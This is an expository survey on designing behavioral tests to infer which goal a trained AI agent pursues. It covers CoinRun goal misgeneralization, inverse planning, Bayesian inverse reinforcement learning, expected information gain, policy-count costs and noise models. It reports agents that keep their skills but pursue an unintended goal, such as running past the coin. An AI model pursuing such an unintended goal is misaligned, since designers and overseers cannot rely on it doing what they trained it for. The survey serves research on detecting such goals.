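# Predicting an agent's behavior under each candidate goal when designing tests of its goals

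## Candidate goals, tests and predicted behavior

A behavioral test of an AI agent's goals is a situation in which agents with different goals would act differently. An experimenter puts the agent in that situation, observes what it does, and revises a list of possible goals accordingly. Researchers need such tests because an agent's past behavior often fits more than one goal. This is common in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and an algorithm makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. The algorithm acts only on behavior in the training situations, where two quite different goals can lead to the same behavior.

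### An agent whose record fits two goals

The textbook case uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each level has the agent's character at the far left and a single coin at the far right, with obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random spots. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication with the coin in the middle of the level. Goal misgeneralization is now the usual name for this failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something its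 designers did not intend.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own version of the *CoinRun* agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In every level, getting the coin and getting to the right end were the same event, so the agent's play could not show which one was its goal until someone moved the coin. Two goals that coincide in training but lead to different behavior elsewhere are an instance of what *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity.

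The agent might also have learned to go to the wall, because in training the coin always lay next to one. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish that goal from "keep moving right", so Langosco and colleagues built a level whose end wall the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or turn back to it, while an agent heading right should carry on. The agent carried on in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. To design that level, they had to predict what an agent with each goal would do in it. Common sense was enough here, but behavior is harder to predict in most situations of interest.

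### Environments, policies and tests

In reinforcement learning, an environment consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, a rule for where the agent starts, and the probability of each next state after an action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, a policy yields a probability distribution over trajectories (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). A rollout is one simulated run, which draws a single trajectory from that distribution.

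A candidate goal is a goal the agent might have, written as a reward function (1 for touching the coin, 0 for everything else) or in words ("get to the right end"). A test is any situation the experimenter can put the agent in, such as a maze layout, a starting position, or a task prompt for an agent built on a language model. A goal's predicted behavior in a test is the distribution over trajectories that the goal implies in that situation.

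A reward function doesn't specify how to act, so getting from it to a distribution over trajectories requires further computation. This usually involves Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a level, with the coin four steps up the left branch and the right end of the level four steps down the other. Each goal gives a reward of 1, which loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Under the coin goal, stepping left has a Q-value of 0.9³, or 0.73. Stepping right adds two steps, one out and one back, so its Q-value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Under the right-end goal, the two values swap. Planning means computing these values, and from them a good policy, for a known reward in a known environment. The calculation is short at this fork, but each action's Q-value depends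 on the Q-values of all the actions that might follow it, so planning in a large environment takes much more computation.

Some tests cannot tell certain pairs of goals apart. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define these tests using a mouse in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner and the rival goal is "go to the corner". They call a layout non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. In a distinguishing layout, some corner-optimal policy does badly at getting the cheese. Training never finds the exact optimum, and they prove that if distinguishing layouts make up a smaller share of training than the shortfall from the optimum that training tolerates, a policy that always heads for the corner can pass as good enough. In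 practice, the share may not need to be large. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

There are also pairs of goals that no layout can separate. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the optimal behavior is the same everywhere under the original and doubled rewards. Such goals may as well share one entry on the list.

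### Inferring a goal from what an agent did

Suppose the experimenter has a list of candidate goals, a prior probability for each, and the predicted behavior for each goal in the chosen test. Bayes' rule then turns an observed trajectory into new probabilities:

P(goal | trajectory, test) ∝ P(trajectory | goal, test) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side is computed for every candidate, and each result is divided by the total so that they add up to 1. The first factor on the right is the predicted behavior, evaluated at the trajectory the agent actually produced. It is the product of the action probabilities at each step. The environment's probabilities, such as those for where the agent starts and where each action takes it, are the same for every goal, so they cancel.

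Cognitive scientists call this procedure inverse planning. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people infer each other's intentions. A planner goes from a goal to actions, so an observer can run the planner for each possible goal and work out which one would most likely have produced the observed actions. In the paper's first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap. When the dot went around the wall despite the gap, viewers were less inclined to think it was heading for the goal just behind the wall. The dot took the same path with and without the gap, but when there was a gap, a planner with that goal would have gone through it. The paper's model shifted in the same way as the viewers' judgments. It assumes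 that agents are roughly rational and take better actions more often, which is called Boltzmann rationality.

Under a given goal, the probabilities of an agent's behavior in separate tests multiply, so evidence about its goal can build up over several tests. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by the same group, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed people a mouse that ran to its cheese by way of an unmarked point in the middle of a box. After one run, people favored the explanation that the mouse simply wanted the cheese. With each further run from a new starting place, they gave more weight to the odder goal of reaching the cheese via that point, because the simple goal made each detour unlikely. The same model also gives the probability of a path in a new environment by averaging the predictions under each goal, weighted by how probable the goal now is.

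When the unknown is a reward function, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir put it in the form above, with a probability distribution over reward functions as the answer.

This method assumes that the true goal is on the list, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals whatever the agent does. It also assumes that the agent will behave in new situations as if it had a stable goal, which training doesn't guarantee. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the second assumption. Brown and Young trained agents to reach particular colored shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. There were 24 objects, making 276 pairs, and each agent played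 100 episodes on every pair. Their model gives each object a single score, and the difference between two scores determines how often an agent picks one object over the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. The agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, but they were considerably more consistent than their training required.

### Expected information gain

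The experimenter can now compare tests before running any. The standard score is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal that a test should bring; *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. For an event with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

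which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Taken literally, the definition asks for an update of the goal probabilities after every outcome the test might have. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, pointed out that an equivalent form, which works with the predictions alone, is often far easier to compute:

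gain = entropy of the pooled prediction − average entropy of the predictions per goal

The pooled prediction is the average of the predicted behaviors, each weighted by the probability of its goal.

In the coin test, the coin and the right end of the level lie on different branches. The coin goal and the right-end goal are equally likely, and the experimenter records only whether the agent reaches the coin. Suppose an agent with the coin goal reaches it with probability 0.9, because it sometimes dies on the way, and an agent with the right-end goal reaches it with probability 0.2, because it sometimes takes the wrong branch. The pooled probability is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.9928 bits. The entropies under the separate goals are 0.4690 and 0.7219 bits, which average to 0.5955. The expected information gain is therefore 0.9928 − 0.5955 = 0.3973 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify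 the goal with certainty.

If the agent reaches the coin, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the coin goal from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. A miss is therefore more informative, giving 0.50 bits against 0.32 for a hit. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, is again 0.397 bits. A second hit in an independent run would raise the probability of the coin goal to 0.95.

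The formula needs both entropies. Pooled entropy alone is high wherever the outcome is hard to predict, including places where it is hard to predict under every goal. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The task was to choose starting squares on a small grid from which to watch an expert, in order to learn the expert's rewards. One square was a "jail" with no way out, where all actions are equally pointless, so the expert picks among them at random whatever its rewards. A scoring rule based only on how unpredictable the actions were chose the jail for every query, which revealed nothing about the rewards. Subtracting the average entropy removes this kind of noise. Choosing tests only for low average entropy would favor the original CoinRun levels, where both goals firmly predict the same outcome. The gain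 is large only when each goal gives a firm prediction and the predictions differ, which is why Houlsby and colleagues named their method for disagreement.

The table shows these cases side by side, with equal priors throughout.

| Test | Reaches coin, coin goal | Reaches coin, right-end goal | Pooled entropy | Average entropy | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.595 | 0.397 |
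| Coin at the right end, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A toss-up under either goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin at a random place (rates from Armstrong and colleagues) | 0.717 | 0.591 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.013 |

The last row uses measured rates. The standard CoinRun agent, which appeared to be running for the right end, picked up randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels because they lay in its path. A script that only moved and jumped rightward picked them up in 55.50%. When Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent further on the reward "get the coin", it reached 71.70%. If the standard and further-trained agents stand for the two goals, one run in a random level gives about a thirtieth as much information as the coin test, because the coin test puts the goals on separate branches.

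Watching the whole trajectory would also help, and can never reduce the gain. Armstrong and colleagues determined what their standard agent was doing by watching it jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. However, the pooled entropy over all possible trajectories can't be calculated with a simple sum, so one has to estimate it from sampled rollouts.

### Where the predictions come from

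The experimenter has to put 0.9 and 0.2 into the formula before the experiment, but has no coin-seeking or end-seeking agent to measure. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, starts from a simulator that produces outcomes for each hypothesis and design, and cautions that the results depend on how well the simulator matches the process that generates the real data. For tests of goals, the simulator has to contain a surrogate, a stand-in agent that pursues one candidate goal in the test so that the experimenter can see the resulting behavior.

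A surrogate can be a planner, which computes Q-values from the rules of the environment and turns them into action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues used one on their grids. It can also be a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the candidate reward, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Of these two, only the trained policy is practical when the environment is too large to plan through exactly. For tests that consist of text and tools, the surrogate can be a language model whose prompt states the goal. Langosco and colleagues considered using trained policies for their definition of goal misgeneralization. They proposed training an agent on each possible reward, collecting its rollouts, and using them to find the probability of a trajectory. They acknowledge in a footnote that this probability can't be computed in practice.

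## How many policies a test score requires

Computing a test's expected information gain requires predicting the agent's behavior under every candidate goal. An experimenter with 20 candidate goals and 500 proposed tests therefore needs 20 × 500 = 10,000 predictions to score them all. If the experimenter then runs the ten tests with the best scores, interpreting the results with Bayes' rule requires only 20 × 10 = 200 predictions. Choosing the tests takes 50 times as many predictions as interpreting them. This ratio is the number of tests proposed divided by the number run, regardless of the number of goals.

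If each prediction requires a policy that takes a minute to compute, choosing the tests takes about a week of computing and interpreting the results takes a little over three hours. Picking the ten tests one at a time doesn't require computing more policies. Each result changes how probable the goals are, but not how an agent with a given goal would act, so the experimenter can store the policies and reuse them.

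The argument that prediction is the bottleneck has four premises:

1. A score needs the predicted behavior of every goal in every proposed test.
2. Each prediction needs a policy.
3. A policy is costly to compute and is no use in a test with a different environment.
4. Computing the policies costs more than running the real agent.

Each premise fails in some settings, and the count can then be very different.

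### Plans in place of policies

A policy covers every state an agent might reach, and a prediction may need much less than that. Where every action has one certain outcome, a plan will do, meaning a fixed sequence of actions. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, used plans to infer an agent's goal from some of its actions. Their method calls an ordinary planning program twice for each candidate goal. One call finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order, and the other finds the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Writing O for the observed actions and c for these costs, they set

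P(O | goal) / P(not O | goal) = exp(−β × [c(goal, O) − c(goal, not O)])

where β is beta, the rationality coefficient. Suppose the cheapest plan for a goal takes 12 steps with the observed actions and 10 steps without them. With a beta of 1, the ratio is e⁻², or 0.14, so an agent with that goal would act as observed with probability 0.12.

In the Block Words test problem, an agent stacks six lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of 20 words. With these 20 goals, each observed run requires solving 40 planning problems. The table gives averages over 15 Block Words problems in which the planner received half of the agent's actions. The last column multiplies the time by 500 to estimate how long it would take to evaluate one possible outcome in each of 500 proposed tests.

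| Planner | Seconds per observed run | True goal among the most likely | One outcome in each of 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheapest plan | 1,423 | 100% | 8.2 days |
| Keeps improving its plans until time runs out | 242 | 100% | 34 hours |
| Stops at the first plan it finds | 53 | 54% | 7.4 hours |

Today's computers are faster than the ones used for these timings, but an expected information gain averages over many possible outcomes per test, and each outcome needs its own pair of calls. The quickest planner missed the true goal in almost half of the problems, which suggests that saving computation on predictions can make the results less accurate.

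Two plans per goal also carry less information than a policy. The formula uses only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many others there are. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, their formula gives those actions a probability of one half, when it should be one quarter.

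A fixed plan also fails when chance affects where actions lead. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to such environments. Its running example is a car that may get a flat tire on any road. The planner has to return a policy because the right next action depends on whether the tire went flat. So a prediction needs a policy in environments with chance, and in other environments it needs one if the experimenter wants the whole distribution over trajectories.

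### Carrying a policy over to another test

The reward function "reach the coin" means the same thing in every level, but a policy that reaches the coin in one level may walk into a wall in the next. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes this as a general difference between reward functions and policies. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

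How well a policy works after its environment is altered depends on the environment. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) trained a policy to copy an expert from 50 runs in a standard environment, then ran it in altered versions. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, the copy scored 22 in mazes with added walls, and −6 with a simulated hopping robot after changes to gravity and the robot's body. Similar changes did no harm with a simulated swimming robot, where the copy scored 130. A policy trained on the reward itself rather than by imitation might adapt better, but it too would have no experience of the new walls.

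Tests that differ only in where the agent starts don't need separate policies. A goal's Q-values cover every state of an environment, so one calculation per goal gives the predicted behavior from every starting square. With 20 candidate goals, 20 policies serve all 500 tests. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) timed such a case on a 10-by-10 grid. Updating the probabilities of the possible reward functions took about five minutes per step on a single processor thread. Scoring the possible starting squares then took negligible time, because the update had already produced the Q-values. When the environment does change, methods that train one surrogate for many layouts or many goals aim to reduce computation in a similar way.

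### Counts from inverse reinforcement learning

The figure of 200 policies for interpretation depends on having a short list of goals. If any reward function might be the true one, the experimenter has to sample reward functions instead of testing every one. Ramachandran and Amir did this with a chain of reward functions, each a small change from the one before. The sampler keeps or rejects each new function according to how well it explains the agent's actions. Measuring this requires the optimal Q-values for that function, and Ramachandran and Amir call finding them "an expensive operation". The basic form of the method solves the full planning problem at every step, possibly thousands of times, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024).

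Ramachandran and Amir's own sampler already avoided most of that work. It stores the current optimal policy and checks whether that policy is still optimal for the next reward function. If it is, the sampler gets the new Q-values by solving a set of linear equations. If it isn't, a few rounds of planning from the old policy usually find the new one. Later samplers do even less computation at each step. But all of these savings apply to environments in which the agent has already acted. The basic estimator in Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper on active inverse reinforcement learning needs a policy for each sampled reward function in every proposed maze it scores.

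Kleine Buening and colleagues dealt with exactly this situation. In their setting, a learner watches an expert over several rounds and chooses the environment for each round, with the aim of working out the expert's reward function. Their score is based on regret, which is the reward a policy misses compared with the best policy for a given goal:

score = average over goals of (reward of the best policy for that goal − reward of the compromise policy)

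The compromise policy has the smallest average regret across the candidate reward functions. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so the compromise is the best policy for the average of those functions. The learner picks the environment with the highest score, where even the compromise has high average regret.

In the earlier fork, the coin is up one branch and the right end of the level is down the other. If a run ends at whichever the agent reaches first, the best policy for either goal earns 0.73. A compromise policy must pick a branch, so it loses nothing under one goal and 0.73 under the other, and the score is 0.36. In a CoinRun training level, where the coin is at the right end, the score is 0. Doubling a reward function doubles the regret but leaves behavior unchanged, so the learner first has to put the candidate reward functions on a common scale.

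Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the score in a small maze with three goal squares and strips of lava. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles, but not the goals or lava, and it saw two expert runs in each maze. With ED-BIRL, the version of their method that samples reward functions as Ramachandran and Amir did, the learner located all three goal squares after three rounds. When the maze stayed the same, the expert went to the nearest goal every time, so the learner never located the other two. Random obstacles did no better. Some random mazes walled the expert in, and in a second version of the maze the shortest route kept leading to the same goal.

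They reserve ED-BIRL for small problems because it takes so much computing. For larger ones they propose ED-AIRL, which makes one new estimate of the reward function after each round and treats the estimates so far as equally likely candidates. To score an environment, it trains one policy for each estimate and one for the best overall guess. Choosing the environment for round k therefore takes k policies for each environment under consideration. If the learner considers N environments per round and takes the first round's environment as given, the total over m rounds is

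N × (2 + 3 + … + m) = N × (m(m + 1)/2 − 1)

The number of policies grows with the square of the number of rounds, because the list of candidates gets longer each round. Five rounds with five environments under consideration take 70 policies, and ten rounds with ten take 540. Kleine Buening and colleagues used these sizes to limit computation, although they had 20 environments available for each task. With simulated robots, five rounds still took between half a day and a full day on one machine. A fixed list of goals would avoid this quadratic growth, because the learner could reuse every policy from earlier rounds.

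This extra computation brought mixed results compared with picking environments at random, which requires no predictions until the expert has acted. New policies were trained on the rewards learned each way, and their performance was measured on the same scale from 0 to 100. In a continuous maze, performance was 68 with the chosen environments and 52 with random ones, and for the swimming robot it was 80 and 45. The test score helped little or not at all in the other two tasks, where performance was 63 and 59 for the hopping robot and 40 either way for a running robot.

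### Running the agent first

Kleine Buening and colleagues use computing freely because their expert is a person whose time is scarce, and they note that an autonomous agent's actions are easier to obtain. Their reason doesn't apply to an experimenter testing an AI agent. A surrogate trained by reinforcement learning needs a great many runs in the test environment before it performs well, whereas the agent can show what it does in one. Even a surrogate that needs no training, such as a language model told to pursue a goal, uses about as much compute per run as an agent built on a similar model. Scoring 500 tests for 20 goals would then take at least 10,000 surrogate runs, and more if each prediction needs several, while running the agent itself on all 500 tests takes 500 runs.

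Instead of choosing tests, the experimenter could run every one and compute predictions only where the agent does something surprising. This works for CoinRun, where an observer doesn't need 10,000 policies to notice that the agent has run past the coin.

In less obvious environments, the experimenter needs a standard for what counts as surprising. A natural choice is the behavior predicted under the leading goal, perhaps the one the designers intended. This requires computing one policy for each of the 500 tests. If ten tests produce surprises, computing policies for the other 19 goals on those tests adds 190, for a total of 690.

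An experimenter who counts only surprising runs as evidence will tend to reject the true goal, because any agent that makes mistakes will eventually produce some. Suppose an agent has the coin goal and runs ten times in the coin test, where an agent with that goal reaches the coin with probability 0.9 and an agent with the right-end goal reaches it with probability 0.2. The agent gets the coin nine times and dies once on the way. Taken alone, the miss lowers the probability of the coin goal from 0.5 to 0.11, but the ten runs together favor the coin goal by about 95,000 to 1. To avoid this error, the experimenter can use the surprising run only to choose the test, then run the agent there several more times and count every new run, whatever happens in it.

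Filtering tests for surprises also discards good evidence. If the agent does what the leading goal predicts in a test where the other goals predict something else, the leading goal should become considerably more probable. An experimenter who skips that test ends up less certain than the agent's behavior would justify.

Running everything first is the better plan if the agent is safe and takes few resources to run, its earlier runs don't affect its later ones, and unusual behavior is easy to spot. It is a bad plan when each run takes hours of work with real tools, could damage something, or leaves a long transcript for a person to read. In those cases the fourth premise fails because running the real agent now takes the most resources, and using compute to choose tests well is most worthwhile.

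### Scores without a prediction for each goal

The remaining way to avoid needing that many policies is to use a score that doesn't require every goal's prediction. Dropping the per-goal term from the formula for expected information gain leaves only the entropy of the pooled prediction. In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a score of this kind, which Bajgar and colleagues call action entropy. It is the entropy of the agent's pooled action probabilities in each state, summed along the trajectories the agent is likely to follow from a given starting state.

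The inescapable "jail" square from the earlier grid example shows why pooled entropy alone can mislead. The agent has five equivalent actions there, so it takes each with probability 1/5 under every goal. The pooled entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, per step. The entropy under each goal is also 2.32 bits, so the information gain is zero.

On a square where two equally likely goals predict two different actions with certainty, the pooled entropy is only 1 bit, but the average entropy under the separate goals is 0, so a single action there reveals which goal the agent has. Action entropy still scores the jail more than twice as high. Nothing can score higher than the jail, because 2.32 bits is the maximum for five actions, and an agent that starts there gets the maximum at every step. Watching the agent there also leaves the probabilities of the goals unchanged, so the next round produces the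 same scores and the same choice.

In the 2025 experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, learners that chose starting squares by information gain had an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 versions of the grid. Choosing by action entropy led to the jail every time. The problem was milder on grids without a jail. In the 2024 experiments, on a grid with a random reward in every square, action entropy did better than random choice at first and then leveled off. Squares with several similarly good actions keep a high entropy even after the learner has nothing left to learn about them.

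Using action entropy reduces the number of policies needed only if the pooled prediction can be made without predicting behavior under each goal, since averaging predictions for 20 goals still requires all 20. A single model trained to imitate the agent's past actions could supply the pooled prediction, but it would fail for CoinRun. The agent ran right in every training level, so the model would predict with near certainty that the agent will run right in the coin test too. The entropy would be close to zero, and the experimenter would discard the test that separates the two goals.

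When the pooled prediction is right, a test's expected information gain can't exceed its pooled entropy, because the full formula starts from the pooled entropy and subtracts a term that is never negative. Low pooled entropy is therefore a sound reason to discard a test, but a high value doesn't justify running it.

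## Models of rationality and noise

Every prediction so far, whether from a planner or a trained policy, also depends on an assumption about how well and how noisily the agent pursues its goal. At the earlier fork, an agent with the coin goal has a Q-value of 0.73 for stepping toward the coin and 0.59 for stepping away. A perfect planner always steps toward the coin, but a clumsy agent with the same goal might step away a third of the time. Both agents have the same reward function, so the experimenter also needs a rule that turns Q-values into action probabilities.

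### Boltzmann, maximum-entropy and slip models

Under Boltzmann rationality, an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on beta and the gap between the Q-values. The gap at the fork is 0.14, so an agent with the coin goal steps toward the coin with probability 0.53 at a beta of 1, 0.80 at a beta of 10 and 0.999 at a beta of 50. Because beta multiplies Q, its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the coin's reward were 10 instead of 1, a beta of 1 would give 0.80.

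The maximum causal entropy model describes an agent that collects reward and also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Its policy maximizes

expected total of γᵗ × [reward at step t + (1/β) × entropy of the action probabilities at step t]

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 at the fork, and the entropy uses natural logarithms. The resulting policy again takes actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), but these Q-values include the bonuses still to come. A state is therefore worth more if it offers several good ways to continue.

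The slip model describes an agent that acts optimally except for rare random errors. Bajgar and colleagues mention models of this kind in their paper on faster Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the agent picks at random among all n actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes one of the m best actions:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε)/m + ε/n for each of the best actions, and ε/n for each of the others

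An ε-greedy agent with two actions and an ε of 0.1 chooses the better action with probability 0.95, whether the other is slightly worse or fatal, whereas a Boltzmann agent makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones.

The models also differ when two actions are equally good. A Boltzmann agent takes each half the time, at any beta. A maximum-entropy agent does so only if the two actions leave it with equal freedom of choice afterwards. Suppose going left leads to a single route, going right leads to a choice of three, and all four routes give the same reward, with no discounting. The maximum-entropy agent goes right 75% of the time, because it gives the four routes equal probability. If the left route's reward is 1 and each right-hand route's is 0.9, it still goes right 73% of the time at a beta of 1, compared with 48% for the Boltzmann agent. An experimenter who assumed Boltzmann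 rationality could mistake this tendency to go right for a preference for something on the right.

Under the slip model, optimality doesn't determine how an agent divides its choices between tied actions. The formula above splits them evenly by convention. Skalse and Abate (2022) remark in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the exact probabilities an optimal policy gives to tied actions would normally carry no information about the reward. A planner that returns a single best action has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by taking whichever action comes first in its code, and the experimenter may mistake that choice for a prediction.

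### How beta changes the best test

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and a test gives the agent one choice between left and right, after which the run ends. In Test X, the Q-value of left is 0.5 higher than that of right under goal A and 0.5 lower under goal B. In Test Y, the Q-value of left is 2 higher under goal A, and the two Q-values are equal under goal B.

At a beta of 1, agents with the two goals go left in Test X with probabilities 0.62 and 0.38. The pooled probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy under the separate goals is 0.956 bits, so the information gain is 0.04 bits. In Test Y the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.5. The pooled entropy is 0.893 bits and the average is 0.764 bits, so the gain is 0.13 bits, about three times the gain from Test X.

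At a beta of 10, an agent in Test X almost always takes the action its goal favors, and the gain rises to 0.94 bits. In Test Y, an agent with goal A now goes left almost every time, but an agent with goal B still does so half the time. The gain in Test Y is 0.31 bits and a higher beta cannot raise it, so Test X is now about three times as informative.

| Assumed noise | Gain in Test X (bits) | Gain in Test Y (bits) |
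|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, beta 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Boltzmann, beta 3 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Boltzmann, beta 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Slips, ε = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The ranking reverses at a beta of about 2.9. Tests with large gaps work better when beta is low, because a noisy agent reveals its goal only where a lot is at stake. When beta is high, the agent reveals its goal even where little is at stake, so tests in which the goals point in opposite directions work better. The maximum-entropy model gives the same numbers as the Boltzmann model here, because the run ends after one choice. Under the slip model, the size of the gap doesn't matter, and Test X is better at every slip rate.

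The slip row assumes that an agent with goal B splits its choices evenly in Test Y. If the planner breaks ties toward left, both goals predict the same behavior and the gain falls to 0. If it breaks them toward right, the gain is 0.71 bits and Test Y looks as good as Test X.

### When the wrong beta picks the wrong goal

A wrong noise model does more damage when the experimenter interprets the results than when they choose the test. A poorly chosen test wastes runs, but the experimenter can repeat it, while repetition can make an error in interpretation worse.

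Suppose the agent has goal A and slips with an ε of 0.1, so that it goes right in Test Y once in 20 runs on average. If it goes left 19 times and right once, the evidence favors goal A by about 20,000 to 1 under the correct slip model. Under a Boltzmann model, the same runs favor A by about 11,000 to 1 if beta is 1, but favor goal B by about 460 to 1 if beta is 10.

The single run to the right causes the reversal. At a beta of 10, an agent with goal A would go right about twice in a billion runs, while an agent with goal B would do so in half of them. That one run therefore favors goal B by about 240 million to 1, and each run to the left favors goal A by only 2 to 1. The agent slips more times over more runs, so the experimenter becomes increasingly confident in the wrong goal.

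The same error can occur with a Boltzmann agent. If the agent has goal A and a true beta of 1, it goes right in 12% of runs, and an experimenter who assumes a beta of 10 will again infer goal B.

### Fixing beta, inferring it or averaging over it

The simplest option is to fix beta in advance. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) do this and describe it as usual in the field. Fixing beta doesn't increase the number of predictions needed, so scoring 500 tests for 20 goals still takes 10,000.

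The experimenter can instead treat beta as a second unknown, with its own prior, and update it along with the goal. If the experimenter had considered betas of 1 and 10 equally likely before the 20 runs above, the evidence would favor goal A by about 5,600 to 1. The one run to the right nearly rules out goal A with a beta of 10, but goal A remains plausible with a beta of 1.

Using five possible values of beta raises the number of action distributions from 10,000 to 50,000. How much extra planning this takes depends on the noise model. Boltzmann agents act on ordinary Q-values, which don't depend on beta, so one planning run per goal and test covers all five. The slip model also needs the best actions only once for all values of ε. For a maximum-entropy agent, beta affects the value of every future state, so each beta needs its own planning run. At a minute per policy, the week of computing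 in the earlier example becomes five weeks. Computing also grows fivefold for surrogates trained by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, if the experimenter trains a separate one for each beta.

Inferring beta also takes more evidence. In a single test, a goal that rewards left 2 more than right at a beta of 1 predicts the same behavior as a goal that rewards left 0.5 more at a beta of 4. An experimenter who knows beta can tell these goals apart, but one who doesn't needs another test in which the ratio between the two reward gaps is different. Candidate rewards also need a common scale before they can share a beta. If one goal gives a reward of 1 and another gives 10, a shared beta models the second agent as ten times as careful for no reason.

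An experimenter can choose between tests without trying to learn beta, by averaging each goal's predictions over the possible betas and then computing the gain. If betas of 1 and 10 are equally likely, the gain is 0.29 bits for Test X and 0.19 for Test Y. Averaging the gains in the table instead gives 0.49 and 0.22. These figures are too high because each gain in the table assumes that the experimenter knows beta when interpreting the result.

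A test's score should count only information about the goal, not information about beta. Suppose that in a third test both goals favor left by 0.5. The result gives no information about the goal but 0.20 bits about whether beta is 1 or 10, so a score that counted both would overrate the test. Such a test is still useful for estimating beta beforehand, and the experimenter may already have the data. In ordinary CoinRun levels, both goals recommend the same actions, so the agent's mistakes are evidence about its noise whichever goal it has. Using those levels to estimate beta works only if the agent is about as noisy in the new tests.

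Instead of modeling noise, an experimenter can assume only that the agent's expected reward is within some amount t of the best possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list this among the assumptions that researchers use to narrow down a reward function. A goal remains a candidate if the agent's policy is within t of optimal for it. The choice of t matters in much the same way as the choice of beta. If t is 1, always going the same way in Test X rules out neither goal, because going the wrong way lowers expected reward by only 0.5. With the same t, always going right in Test Y rules out goal A. If t is 0.4, always going the same way in Test X rules out one of the goals. This method narrows the set of candidate goals but doesn't assign them probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate expected information gain.

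### What happens in theory when the model is wrong

Some theoretical results suggest that errors in beta are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that has unlimited observations but assumes the wrong rule for the agent's behavior. If the agent is Boltzmann rational and the learner is wrong only about beta, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. If the agent follows some other rule, the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward, provided that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An agent that acts optimally except for rare random slips meets that condition. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal agent has no such guarantee.

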